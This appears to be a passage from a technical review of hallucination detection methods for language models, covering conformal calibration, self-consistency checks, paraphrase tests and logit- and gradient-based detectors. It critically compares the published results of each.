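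Li and colleagues combine several scores because no single score works best everywhere. Flagging an answer whenever any one score looks unusual would produce too many false alarms, so they use stricter limits. With four scores and a target false-alarm rate of 10%, and ignoring a small safety margin, the method flags an answer if at least one p-value is at most 0.012, at least two are at most 0.024, at least three are at most 0.036 or all four are at most 0.048. If the calibration set is large enough, the false-alarm rate stays within the target with high probability. The required size depends on the target, the margin, the desired certainty and the number of scores, but not on the model or subject.

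The guarantee relies on correct labels and on calibration questions that are representative of those the product will receive and answer correctly. If users start asking about something else, or the developer updates the model, the old ranking may no longer apply.

Even with perfect labels, the method does not limit how many errors it misses. A detector that gave every answer a random score would satisfy the guarantee by flagging 10% of right answers, but it would flag only 10% of wrong ones. The calibration set contains no wrong answers, so it can't show how they score. Li and colleagues say that the detection rate "cannot be theoretically guaranteed". Stubborn errors are the extreme case because their q is 1, so if disagreement is the only score, no useful threshold will flag them. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) separates repeated wrong answers from those that vary and finds that agreement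 signals detect the repeated ones less well.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, the combined method flagged 57% to 71% of hallucinations on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, and 82% to 91% on TriviaQA, at a false-alarm rate of 10%. These experiments don't test the guarantee, because the researchers set the threshold empirically to reach that rate. They note that 1,000 calibration questions were too few for a strong theoretical result.

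The detection rates probably also make the method look better than it is, because of how the researchers labelled the questions. They counted a question as answered correctly only if at least 18 of the 20 sampled answers overlapped enough with the reference answer. A question that the model got right 17 times out of 20 therefore counted as a hallucination, so the labels depended partly on how much the answers disagreed. For the same reason, the bound on false alarms covers only questions that the model answers correctly almost every time. It doesn't cover correct answers to questions that the model answers inconsistently, even though a consistency test tends to flag them.

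Limiting the errors that get through requires calibration data that includes errors. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) describes a method that uses such data. It splits a response into separate claims, scores each by how often it recurs across samples, and deletes those below a threshold. The researchers fit the threshold on one half of a set of labeled responses and tested it on the other half. Across 1,000 random splits, the average factuality of the remaining claims closely matched the target, but results for individual calibration sets varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Errors that recur across samples would not break the guarantee, but the threshold would have to rise, and the method would delete more true claims along with the false ones.

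### Why labelled errors matter

No test that uses only a model's answers can be right in every case. If two worlds differed only in whether NBC or ABC first aired *Seinfeld*, an identical model in each would give the same answers to the same questions. The test would then reach the same verdict in both worlds and be wrong in one. This doesn't tell us how often a test errs in practice, where models learn from text that usually gets such facts right.

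Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, study a detector that also receives true statements. In their setup, a "world" is a set of true statements, and the detector is given a list of candidate worlds, one of which is real. It receives the real world's statements one at a time, and every one eventually appears. It can also check whether the language model is able to output a given statement. After each step, it guesses whether the language model can output anything false. It succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point on, however long that takes.

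They prove that such a detector exists exactly when a learner could work out from true statements alone which candidate world is real. Researchers in language learning theory have studied that problem since the 1960s, and for most collections of candidates, no learner can solve it. The proof builds a learner from a detector. From true statements alone, a learner can eventually rule out any candidate world that lacks one of them, but not a candidate that contains every true statement plus some falsehoods. With a hallucination detector, the learner can rule out those candidates too, by testing each one as if it were a language model's output.

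The example in the paper appears to be mistaken. Karbasi and colleagues state that no detector works when the candidate worlds are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. But the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far eventually identifies the right candidate, so by their own theorem a detector exists.

The difficulty does arise for other collections. Suppose the candidates are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, together with the set of all positive whole numbers, and the model can output every positive whole number. The model hallucinates in every finite world but not in the infinite one. An adversary can show the detector the number 1 repeatedly until it reports a hallucination, as it eventually must in case the world is {1}. The adversary then shows it 2 until it does so again, then 3, and so on. Over the whole sequence the detector sees every number,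 so the real world is the infinite one and the model never hallucinates, yet the false reports never stop. True examples alone can't show whether an unfamiliar statement is false or just hasn't come up yet.

Labelled errors remove the obstacle for every countable collection of worlds. If the detector sees every statement marked true or false, it only has to check whether the model can output any statement marked false. This procedure guarantees little in practice, because the detector may need any number of labels and will report that the model makes no errors until it reaches one that the model can make. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and whether it could cope with mistakes in the labels.

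Their conclusion that expert feedback is "fundamentally necessary" is too strong as a claim about products. The theorem concerns certainty in the limit about whether a model ever produces a falsehood, and it does not involve prompts. A paraphrase test judges one answer at a time and is useful if it is right often enough. The same caution applies to an argument that *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts, which reduces a model's detection of its own hallucinations to the halting problem, a task that no program can solve for every input. That argument rules out a perfect detector, but not one that catches most wrong answers about television networks.

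### A bound on both kinds of error, relative to an expert model

*A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI* (Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues, 2026) obtains bounds on both false alarms and misses by testing for agreement with a larger model instead of truth. A token from the small "student" model counts as correct if the larger "expert" model produced the same token at the same position. The method reduces the student's internal state at each token to a single number and accepts the token if that number is above a threshold.

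Their theorem bounds the error in using past data to estimate the probability that the method accepts a token that matches the expert's and the probability that it rejects one that doesn't. With 1,000 mismatched examples of a token, for instance, the estimated rejection rate is within about 4.6 percentage points of the true one, with a probability of at least 95%. The rate of missed mismatches can be measured here because the data include labelled mismatches. The basic theorem assumes that the examples are independent, but tokens in a text are not. An extension allows for dependence that fades with distance, but its bounds are looser.

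Matching an expert's tokens doesn't show that an answer is correct, because the expert may be wrong. A mismatch doesn't show an error either, since a student that writes "NBC first aired it" when the expert wrote "It first aired on NBC" says the same thing with almost every token out of place. Ermilova and colleagues describe the scores as "not factuality guarantees". To judge whole responses, they train a separate classifier on labelled examples, a step the theorem doesn't cover. For four small models answering medical questions, a simple version of this classifier, trained on labels from another language model, had a balanced accuracy of 0.66 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance.

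## Controlled comparisons: does rewording the question beat repeating it?

SAC3 beat a self-check by about seven points of AUROC on open-ended questions, but its trial may have changed the temperature as well as the wording. A clean comparison would change only the wording and keep the number of answers, the temperature and the method of comparing answers the same. The 2025 trial closest to this design found that rewording alone made almost no difference on average, while a better way of grouping answers by meaning helped every time.

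### The two standard self-checks

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, compares one particular answer with other answers that the same model gives to the same question. It has several versions. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark of hallucination detectors, implement one that relies on an entailment model. They split the answer into sentences, and the entailment model estimates the probability that each sampled answer contradicts each sentence. The risk score is the average for the worst sentence:

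risk = maxⱼ (1/K) × Σₖ P(sample *k* contradicts sentence *j*)

K is the number of samples. Suppose a model answers "ABC first aired *Seinfeld*", and five further samples name NBC three times and ABC twice. If the entailment model assigns each comparison a probability of 0 or 1, the risk score is 3/5, or 0.6.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal published in *Nature* in 2024, measures how widely the sampled answers are spread over different meanings. Two answers go into the same group if an entailment model judges that each follows from the other. The score is

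H = −Σ p(C) × ln p(C)

where p(C) is the share of answers in group C. Some versions weight the answers by the model's own probabilities instead of counting them equally. Here are five answers to the *Seinfeld* question:

| Answer | Group |
|---|---|
| NBC | 1 |
| It was NBC | 1 |
| The National Broadcasting Company | 1 |
| ABC | 2 |
| The ABC network | 2 |

The entropy is −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4), or 0.67. It would be 0 if all five answers meant the same thing and 1.61 if all five differed in meaning. If the entailment model failed to match "The National Broadcasting Company" with "NBC", there would be three groups and the entropy would rise to 1.05, although the answers had not changed.

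Semantic entropy scores the question rather than a particular answer. In this example it is 0.67 whether the user saw "NBC" or "ABC", while SelfCheckGPT gives "NBC" a risk of 0.4 and "ABC" a risk of 0.6. Both methods give a score of 0 to an error that the model repeats in every sample.

### Rewording and grouping, tested separately

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, added rewording to semantic entropy. A language model writes three rewordings of the question, and a filter removes near-duplicates and rewordings that are too similar to the original or too different from it. The model under test answers each rewording eight times at a temperature of 0.8, and the method computes the entropy over all 24 answers.

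They also changed how they group answers. Their method first merges identical answers, then answers with very similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), then answers that an entailment model matches. Finally, it rechecks the borderline pairs. They argue that the entailment model alone is unreliable when answers vary in length.

The trial used 500 questions from TriviaQA and 500 from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The models answered the SQuAD questions both with and without the passage. Tong and colleagues tested rewording and grouping separately and together, so their AUROC figures show what each contributes.

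| Questions | Model | Repeated | Reworded | Repeated, new grouping | Reworded, new grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama3-8B | 0.828 | 0.840 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-14B | 0.817 | 0.829 | 0.833 | 0.887 |
| SQuAD, no passage | Llama3-8B | 0.766 | 0.751 | 0.800 | 0.806 |
| SQuAD, no passage | Qwen3-14B | 0.669 | 0.633 | 0.701 | 0.754 |
| SQuAD, with passage | Llama3-8B | 0.614 | 0.547 | 0.730 | 0.711 |
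| SQuAD, with passage | Qwen3-14B | 0.533 | 0.575 | 0.706 | 0.705 |

With the ordinary grouping, rewording raised AUROC in three rows and lowered it in three, for an average change of −0.009. Without rewording, the new grouping raised AUROC in all six rows, by 0.069 on average. With the new grouping, rewording added 0.054 for Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA and 0.053 on SQuAD without the passage. In the other four rows, its effect was between −0.019 and +0.006.

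One possible reason rewording needs good grouping is that different questions lead to differently worded answers, which a weak grouping method counts as different meanings. This would explain the pattern for Qwen3-14B, but Llama3-8B gained almost nothing from rewording under either grouping.

Tong and colleagues pool 24 answers when they reword the question but do not state how many the repeated-question baseline used, so the numbers may not have been equal. If the baseline used eight, rewording failed to help with the ordinary grouping despite having three times as much data, which would make that result stronger evidence against rewording. The same imbalance would weaken the two gains for Qwen3-14B, since extra answers alone could have produced them. Those gains are also only slightly larger than the margin of error for a single AUROC from 500 questions, about ±0.04.

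In the same trial, Tong and colleagues also applied rewording to another detector, which measures how far apart the answers' embeddings are. Its AUROC rose in three of the six settings and fell in three, with an average change close to zero, which supports the same conclusion.

These results don't settle whether SAC3 works, because SAC3 compares each new answer with the original one. In the example of 3691, the three new answers agree with each other but contradict the original. SAC3 flags the error, but the method of Tong and colleagues would miss it because the entropy over the new answers is 0. Their trial shows that rewording adds little to a measure of spread, but it doesn't show whether rewording adds more when a test compares new answers with the one the user saw.

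A much simpler method did nearly as well in some settings. It uses the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true. On TriviaQA with Llama3-8B, the simpler method had an AUROC of 0.864, against 0.871 for rewording with the new grouping. With Qwen3-14B the gap was wider, 0.849 against 0.887.

### Rewording the answer instead of the question

*Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) presents MetaQA, a detector that rewrites the answer instead of the question. In software testing, a metamorphic relation is a rule about how a program's output should change when its input changes. Here the rule is that if an answer is true, a restatement of it should also be true and a negation of it should be false.

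The model first gives a short answer, such as "ABC first aired *Seinfeld*". It then writes several restatements ("*Seinfeld* premiered on ABC") and several negations ("*Seinfeld* did not first air on ABC"). In separate queries, the model judges whether each sentence is true, replying "yes", "no" or "not sure". A "no" to a restatement or a "yes" to a negation scores 1, "not sure" scores 0.5, and the other replies score 0. MetaQA averages these into a risk score and flags the answer if the result is at least 0.5. For example, if the model replies "no" and "yes" to two restatements and "yes" and "not sure" to two negations, the risk score is (1 + 0 + 1 + 0.5)/4, or 0.625, so MetaQA flags the answer.

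Rewording can expose an error that repetition misses. When asked how much of the brain people use, a model answered "about 10%", a popular myth, and mostly repeated it when sampled again. SelfCheckGPT gave the answer a risk of 0.2. MetaQA gave it 0.75, because the model rejected restatements of its own claim. However, MetaQA also uses negations of the answer, which the model can get wrong. For the same question, the model offered "90% of their brains are typically unused by humans" as a negation, although that sentence repeats the myth.

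Yang and colleagues compared MetaQA with SelfCheckGPT on 1,582 questions from three datasets. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are wrong) with recall (the share of wrong answers that the detector flags). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. These are the averages over the three datasets:

| Model | SelfCheckGPT | MetaQA |
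|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.403 | 0.584 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.455 | 0.644 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.449 | 0.589 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.229 | 0.427 |

The paper's abstract reports slightly different figures for Mistral-7B, 0.435 for MetaQA and 0.205 for SelfCheckGPT, an improvement of 112%. The averages in the table give an improvement of 86%. Either way, the gain is large relative to a very low starting point, and MetaQA still missed about two thirds of Mistral-7B's wrong answers. The claim that MetaQA was more precise with every model also conflicts with the detailed results. With GPT-3.5, SelfCheckGPT's average precision was 0.654 and MetaQA's was 0.615.

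A detector's F1 depends partly on how often the model is wrong. Mistral-7B got 51% of the HotpotQA questions wrong, so flagging every answer would have given a precision of 0.51, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.675. MetaQA scored 0.500 on those answers and SelfCheckGPT 0.332, both lower than flagging everything. GPT-4o got only 28% of the questions wrong, so flagging everything would have scored 0.44, well below MetaQA's 0.658. AUROC would have made the comparison easier to interpret, because it does not depend on a threshold or on the error rate.

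The comparison may also have been unfair to SelfCheckGPT. Yang and colleagues state that they set every model to a temperature of 0.1 in all experiments. That leaves a self-check little variation to measure. They found that MetaQA works best at low temperatures, so the setting suited one method and probably handicapped the other. (A different passage mentions 0.5 as the best temperature for SelfCheckGPT, and it is unclear whether the main trial used it.)

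Token use does not explain MetaQA's advantage. With GPT-3.5, MetaQA used about 1,600 tokens per question, compared with about 1,800 for SelfCheckGPT and 100 for a plain answer. But even if the comparison were fair, it would provide little evidence about rewording questions, because MetaQA replaces open questions with true-or-false judgements, which is closer to asking a model whether its own answer is true.

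### When answers to reworded questions agree

Zare and Shamsfard (2025), in *Consistent Responses to Paraphrased Questions as Evidence Against Hallucination*, measured how likely an unflagged answer is to be right, using 100 questions in Persian and 100 in English. The questions cover five subjects, from science to cinema, and each has a single correct answer. GPT-4o wrote ten rewordings of each question, and the researchers picked the four most faithful and grammatical. They then put the original and these four rewordings to GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B.

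| Model | Language | Questions answered correctly | Consistent answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | English | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | Persian | 78% | 99% |
| Llama 3 70B | English | 87% | 97% |
| Llama 3 70B | Persian | 65% | 100% |

Agreement was most informative for Llama 3 in Persian, where the model made the most mistakes. In English, GPT-4o was right on 92% of questions before any consistency check, so there was little room to improve. The samples are also small. Llama 3 answered 65 Persian questions correctly, and all of its consistent answers were correct, so at most 65 answers were consistent. Even with no errors in 65 answers, the true error rate could be as high as about 4.5%.

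Zare and Shamsfard did not compare their results with those from asking the original question five times. Repetition alone might have produced the same figures, so the study supports consistency as a signal of hallucination but gives no evidence that rewording the question improves that signal.

The study does contain a possible example of an error that persists when the question is reworded. Asked which country has the longest national anthem, GPT-4o answered "Greece" to every version of the question. Greece's anthem has a very long text, but the official anthem with the longest music is Uruguay's. The researchers rewrote the question to distinguish length of text from length of music, and GPT-4o still answered "Greece" every time. They were not certain of the correct answer, since their sources disagreed.

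Such errors were rare here but common in the SAC3 trial, where more than a third of the false claims about senators passed the paraphrase test with GPT-4. The questions probably account for much of the difference. Zare and Shamsfard asked about single facts that GPT-4o usually knew, while the senator questions required the model to combine two facts, and no senator matched both. A figure such as 99% therefore applies only to the kind of question tested.

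When GPT-4o's answers to the five versions disagreed, a majority answer was right for 61% of the Persian questions and 43% of the English ones. For Llama 3, it was right for 18% and 31%. These percentages probably come from very few questions (61% could be 11 out of 18, and 43% could be 3 out of 7). Still, a product that abstained at every disagreement would have withheld a fair number of correct majority answers from GPT-4o.

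A Llama model judged whether two answers agreed, and its judgments matched one author's labels 97.8% of the time. Judging agreement is easy when answers are short and have a single correct value, and it would be harder with longer answers.

### How far self-checks vary between tasks and models

OpenHalDet compares 16 hallucination detectors, none of which rewords the question. It does show how much the results of standard self-checks, the baseline for rewording, depend on the test. Li and colleagues ran every detector on the same answers from four models, across 17 datasets that include trivia, summaries, mathematics and code. The self-checks used five samples drawn at temperature 1. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers by comparing them with references. Depending on the dataset, a hallucination is a false answer, a summary that departs from its source or a program that doesn't work.

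The table gives average AUROC multiplied by 100. Perplexity measures how little probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. In self-evaluation, the model judges whether its answer is correct. SAPLMA is a classifier that Li and colleagues trained on labelled examples of the model's internal states.

| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
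| SelfCheckGPT (entailment) | 67.9 | 69.6 | 62.5 | 62.2 |
| Semantic entropy | 62.1 | 60.3 | 58.8 | 58.4 |
| Perplexity | 66.4 | 73.2 | 64.8 | 68.6 |
| Self-evaluation | 67.2 | 69.7 | 71.8 | 70.6 |
| SAPLMA | 74.5 | 78.4 | 75.7 | 73.3 |

SelfCheckGPT matched self-evaluation on the two Llama models but scored eight to nine points lower on the Qwen models. Its scores differed even more between tasks. With Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 92.0 on TriviaQA and 83.3 on school mathematics, but only 53.0 on one set of programming problems and 52.6 on questions about theorems. A method that beats SelfCheckGPT on trivia might therefore do worse than it on another task. Almost all the evidence on rewording comes from short factual questions.

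On TriviaQA, SelfCheckGPT scored 84.5 with the 3B model and 92.0 with the 8B model, but only 72.0 with Llama-3.3-70B. Asking the 70B model for a confidence score did better, at 80.4. This pattern could arise if the larger model's remaining errors are more consistent, but the result doesn't prove that, because the three models come from different releases and get different questions wrong.

The semantic entropy figures probably understate how well the method can work. On mathematics with Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 50.9, while SelfCheckGPT scored 81.0 from the same five samples. Li and colleagues replaced the entailment model used in some earlier versions because it would not run on their system, and they weight each answer by the probability of the whole sequence. If they sum log-probabilities over all tokens, a difference of 0.05 in average log-probability between two 100-token answers gives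 the likelier one about 148 times the weight (e⁵). One answer then dominates, and the entropy is close to 0 even if the five answers disagree. As in the trial by Tong and colleagues, how a method groups and weights answers can matter more than how it obtains them.

Weak detectors also look better in OpenHalDet than they would in use. Before computing AUROC, Li and colleagues use the test set to choose the direction of each detector's scores, so they reverse the scores of a detector that rates right answers as riskier. In a real product, nobody would know in advance that a score needed reversing. Because of this step, no AUROC can fall below 50, and on one programming set with only 33 test answers from Llama-3.2-3B, a detector that gave random scores would average about 59.

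A detector's scores can be reversed, so that correct answers tend to get higher risk scores than wrong ones. In *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), this happened with three of the six detectors tested, including semantic entropy, on models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Self-evaluation did best, with an AUROC of 0.688, followed by a self-check with 0.638, but this ranking is tentative because the trial had only 600 answers. One of the baselines in Tong and colleagues' study, which scores uncertainty about individual tokens, may also have been reversed. Its AUROC on TriviaQA with Llama3-8B was 0.172. Reversing the scores would make it 0.828, the same as ordinary semantic entropy.

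Li and colleagues also measured running time with Llama-3.2-3B on four of the datasets. SelfCheckGPT took 441 seconds per 100 questions, almost all of it to generate the five extra answers, while perplexity took 4.5 seconds. In the full evaluation, SelfCheckGPT's average AUROC on those four datasets was 69.4 and perplexity's was 67.3. Perplexity requires token probabilities, which some providers withhold, but a developer who has them can get most of the benefit in about 1% of the time. A test that rewords the question takes even longer than SelfCheckGPT, so it needs a larger gain in accuracy to justify the extra time.

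### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, so a consistency test can compare the steps as well as the answers. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, argue that comparing only final answers misses errors in these models. They asked a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for the home city of the multinational company that Robert Smith founded. Three of its four answers were New York, but the reasoning behind them named different companies, including Ogilvy and Smith Barney. The original answer, New York, was wrong. A self-check would find that only one of the three further samples conflicted with it, giving a risk of 0.33, and would pass the answer at a threshold of 0.5.

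Their detector, RACE, starts from a formula for the combined uncertainty of the reasoning R and the answer A, given the question Q:

H(R, A | Q) = H(R | Q) + H(A | Q) − I(R; A | Q)

The first term on the right is the uncertainty of the reasoning, and the second is the uncertainty of the answer. The third, the mutual information, measures how much knowing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the answer. Combined uncertainty is high if the reasoning varies, the answers vary, or the two are only weakly related.

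RACE estimates these terms indirectly. A small model first condenses each chain of reasoning to its essential steps. An entailment model then checks whether the sampled reasoning contradicts the steps behind the original answer. A version of semantic entropy measures the spread of the answers, and a third score measures how well the original reasoning predicts the sampled answers. A fourth score, which doesn't come from the formula, is the share of names and other entities in the full reasoning that are missing from the condensed version. A high share suggests that the model considered many ideas it did not use. RACE simply adds the four scores, which are on different scales, so the formula motivates the method but doesn't show that the sum is the right measure.

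Wang and colleagues report that RACE performed best overall among the detectors they compared, including SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy. RACE needs the text of the model's reasoning, so developers can't use it with providers that hide this text. It may also penalize sound answers, since a model can reach the same correct result by several routes. To reduce this risk, RACE counts only contradictions between steps, not every difference.

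RACE and the self-check that Kalai and colleagues ran on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other recent models both repeat the identical question, so neither compares repetition with rewording. The trials that reword questions used older or much smaller models, the strongest of which was GPT-4o. Reasoning could reduce the value of rewording, because a model that works through a problem may recover from an awkward phrasing. The errors that remain after reasoning could also be mainly those that persist under every wording. A developer who wants to add a paraphrase test to a current reasoning model would have to compare it with plain repetition on that model, using the same number of answers for each.

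## Experiments that separate consistent answers from correct ones

A model can change its answers to most of the questions in a test and still get the same score. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi tested 16 open models on multiple-choice questions in 10 to 50 prompt forms each. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama2-13B-Chat's accuracy stayed close to 35% in every form, but its answers to about 60% of the questions changed with the form. Accuracy held steady because each new form turned some wrong answers into right ones and about as many right answers into wrong ones.

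### Sorting answers by consistency and correctness

Ganesh and colleagues tested models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, the newest from 2024, on eight benchmarks. They took the option with the highest probability under the model instead of sampling an answer, so every change of answer came from the prompt. Their main measure, ambiguity, is the share of questions on which at least two prompt forms lead to different answers.

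The table shows two models' results on three of the benchmarks. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions, and Wiki-FACTOR tests whether a model can identify the true continuation of a Wikipedia passage.

| Benchmark | What changed | Forms | Llama2-13B-Chat: accuracy | Llama2-13B-Chat: ambiguity | Llama3-8B-Instruct: accuracy | Llama3-8B-Instruct: ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
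| TruthfulQA | Order of six example questions | 50 | 33.0% | 21.8% | 39.3% | 17.1% |
| Wiki-FACTOR | Wording, by automatic paraphrase | 10 | 50.3% | 47.1% | 48.4% | 42.3% |
| Med-HALT | Order of the answer options | 20 | 34.8% | 60.5% | 34.6% | 31.0% |

A question counts as ambiguous if even one form gets a different answer, so measured ambiguity tends to rise with the number of forms. To classify individual questions, Ganesh and colleagues use self-consistency, the chance that two randomly chosen forms get the same answer, and count a question as consistent if this is at least 0.8. If 18 of 20 forms get one answer and the other two share a different answer, 154 of the 190 pairs agree. The score is 0.81, so the question is consistent even though it also counts as ambiguous. With a split of 17 to 3, the score falls to 0.73 and the question is inconsistent.

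Consistency tests sort answers into three groups: consistently right, consistently wrong and random. A right answer counts as random if the model's answer varies between forms of the question, because another form could have produced a wrong one. Typical accuracy on TruthfulQA and Med-HALT was 25% to 30%, but the models were consistently right on only 15% to 20% of the questions.

Most errors on TruthfulQA were consistent. For example, Llama3-8B-Instruct kept choosing Rosa Parks as the first person to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger during the US civil rights movement, although Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. Errors on Med-HALT were much more often random, so a paraphrase test would detect a larger share of them.

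The two benchmarks are harder to compare than they seem, because the researchers reordered the examples in TruthfulQA, which left the question itself unchanged, but the answer options in Med-HALT. Reordering options can expose a habit unrelated to medicine, since a model that always picked the first option would change its answer with most shuffles while its accuracy stayed at the level of guessing. Ten of the 16 models scored below 29% on Med-HALT, not far above the 20% to 25% that guessing would give. Of the three benchmarks, only Wiki-FACTOR used real paraphrases. Ambiguity there was between 37% and 48% for all 16 models, but nobody checked that the paraphrases kept the original meaning.

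Two results from the other benchmarks show that consistency can reveal little about knowledge. On True-False, a set of statements to judge, GPT-J-6B was right 51% of the time and gave both verdicts on every statement, depending on the examples that came before it. On FEVER, a set of claims to verify, Bloom-7.1B was right 50% of the time but changed its verdict on only 0.6% of the claims. Both models were about as accurate as random guessing, but a consistency test would have flagged only GPT-J-6B.

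### What four detectors respond to

A paraphrase test measures consistency by design. Ganesh and colleagues tested whether detectors that neither repeat nor reword the question also measure consistency. They computed four scores from the default prompt: perplexity, entropy across the answer options, the similarity of the model's internal states with and without the answer, and the probability that the model says "Yes" when asked whether its answer is correct. They call the last score SelfCheck, although it involves no resampling.

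For each model, a detector's scores were averaged separately over the right and wrong answers, giving 16 pairs of averages. A Wilcoxon test checked whether the differences leaned in one direction more than chance would explain. The test was then repeated for consistent and inconsistent answers. Across four detectors and three benchmarks, the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05) in 11 of 12 cases for consistency and 6 of 12 for correctness. On TruthfulQA, all four detectors separated consistent answers from inconsistent ones, but none separated right answers from wrong ones.

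Ganesh and colleagues' conclusion that such techniques detect consistency, "not correctness", is too strong, because half of the tests for correctness found a difference. On Wiki-FACTOR, the yes-or-no check separated correct answers from incorrect ones (p = 0.001) more clearly than consistent answers from inconsistent ones (p = 0.058).

The p-values also don't measure the size of any difference. If all 16 models differ in the same direction, p is about 0.00003, even if each difference is too small to be useful. Averages hide the overlap between groups, whereas an AUROC would have shown how well each detector ranks individual answers. Models from the same family also tend to share training data, so the 16 models are not independent observations.

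The description of the test seems incomplete. The comparison of right and wrong answers doesn't use the 0.8 consistency threshold, so changing the threshold shouldn't affect it. But when the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.7, the p-value for the yes-or-no check on Wiki-FACTOR rose from 0.001 to 0.176.

### Retrieval adds an inconsistency of its own

Retrieved documents can correct errors that no consistency test would catch. Ganesh and colleagues added a Wikipedia search to all 16 models using BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query. They searched separately for each of ten automatic paraphrases of the items in Wiki-FACTOR and FEVER. Many questions moved into the consistently right group. Among the remaining errors, more moved from consistent to random than the reverse.

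The researchers attribute this to the search, which fetches different documents for different wordings. With Llama3-8B-Instruct on Wiki-FACTOR, the fetched documents varied for 27% of the consistently right questions, 45% of the consistently wrong ones and 73% of the random ones. The results on FEVER support this explanation much less. The corresponding figures were 88%, 90% and 93%, and the random group had the lowest figure for two of the other models.

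In one example, the model usually gave 1992 as the year a bar owner named Tarracino retired. The correct year is 1989, and only some rewordings of the question retrieved the document that contains it. The model answered 1989 when it had that document and 1992 when it didn't, so self-consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.45. The inconsistency is useful here because a paraphrase test could now flag a previously consistent error. In another example, the model had been consistently right about a boxer's training until some rewordings retrieved unrelated pages, and self-consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.49.

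A developer who adds a paraphrase test to a product with search can therefore either run a new search for each rewording or keep the original documents. A new search tests the whole system, but it can flag a correct answer because a later search failed. Keeping the original documents tests only whether the model reads them consistently. A search method that compares meanings instead of words might vary less between rewordings, but Ganesh and colleagues tested only BM25.

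### How common stubborn errors are

In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) drew ten answers per question from LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on SQuAD. For about 12% of the hallucinations, all ten answers were identical. The share would be higher if answers with the same meaning but different wording also counted as matching.

Someone who sees a unanimous set of answers needs to know the chance that they are all wrong. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the data for this by singling out the questions on which every sampled answer had the same meaning, so that semantic entropy was 0. The last column shows how well the paper's own detector, described below, ranked these answers.

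| Model | Questions | Unanimous answers that were wrong | AUROC of Semantic Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese SimpleQA | 44% | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 25% | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | Chinese SimpleQA | 23% | 0.589 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | TriviaQA | 14% | 0.658 |

In Zare and Shamsfard's trial, by contrast, at most 3% of the answers that stayed the same when the questions were reworded were wrong. Their questions were easier, and rewording may also have changed some wrong answers that the model would have given again if asked the same question.

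### Reading the model's raw scores

Semantic Energy looks for doubt that probabilities conceal. A model first computes a logit, or raw score, for every possible token and then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The conversion keeps only the differences between logits. If two candidate tokens have logits of 10 and 8, the first gets a probability of 88%, and it gets the same 88% if the logits are 2 and 0. Ma and colleagues argue that higher logits indicate that the model had more training on the subject, so they use the logits directly:

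U = −(1/n) × Σ (average logit of the tokens in each answer)

The sum covers all answers with the same meaning as the one under test, and *n* is the total number of samples. A higher U means greater risk. Two unanimous sets of answers can therefore get different scores, even though both have a semantic entropy of 0.

Across all questions, the method raised AUROC by 3 to 6 points over semantic entropy. On the unanimous answers, its AUROC was 0.59 to 0.67, where semantic entropy scores 0.5 by definition. This is a weak signal in practice, because a threshold that accepts 95% of the right unanimous answers would also accept 80% to 88% of the wrong ones. Ma and colleagues used semantic entropy as their only baseline, so the trial doesn't show whether a simpler score, such as perplexity, would have done as well. The method also needs access to the logits, and they acknowledge that ordinary training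 does not directly control the size of the logits, which limits how far they can be interpreted as confidence.

### Measuring gradient sensitivity

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss, which is high when the model gives the correct text a low probability. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) hypothesize in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* that a fact learned from many contexts sits in a flat region, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, and that a stubborn error, memorized from a few odd examples, sits in a narrow pit, where the same changes raise the loss steeply.

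Calculating this curvature directly is expensive, so their method, EPGS, estimates it in four steps.

1. Let the model answer, and pick out the named entity in the answer, such as "ABC".
2. Compute the gradient *g*, which records how the loss for that entity changes with each weight in the model's last block of layers.
3. Add random noise to the numbers that represent the question, and compute a second gradient, *g′*.
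4. Multiply the length of the first gradient by the change in direction:

S = ‖g‖ × (1 − cos(g, g′))

If the noise leaves the direction unchanged, the cosine is 1 and the score is 0. A high score suggests an error.

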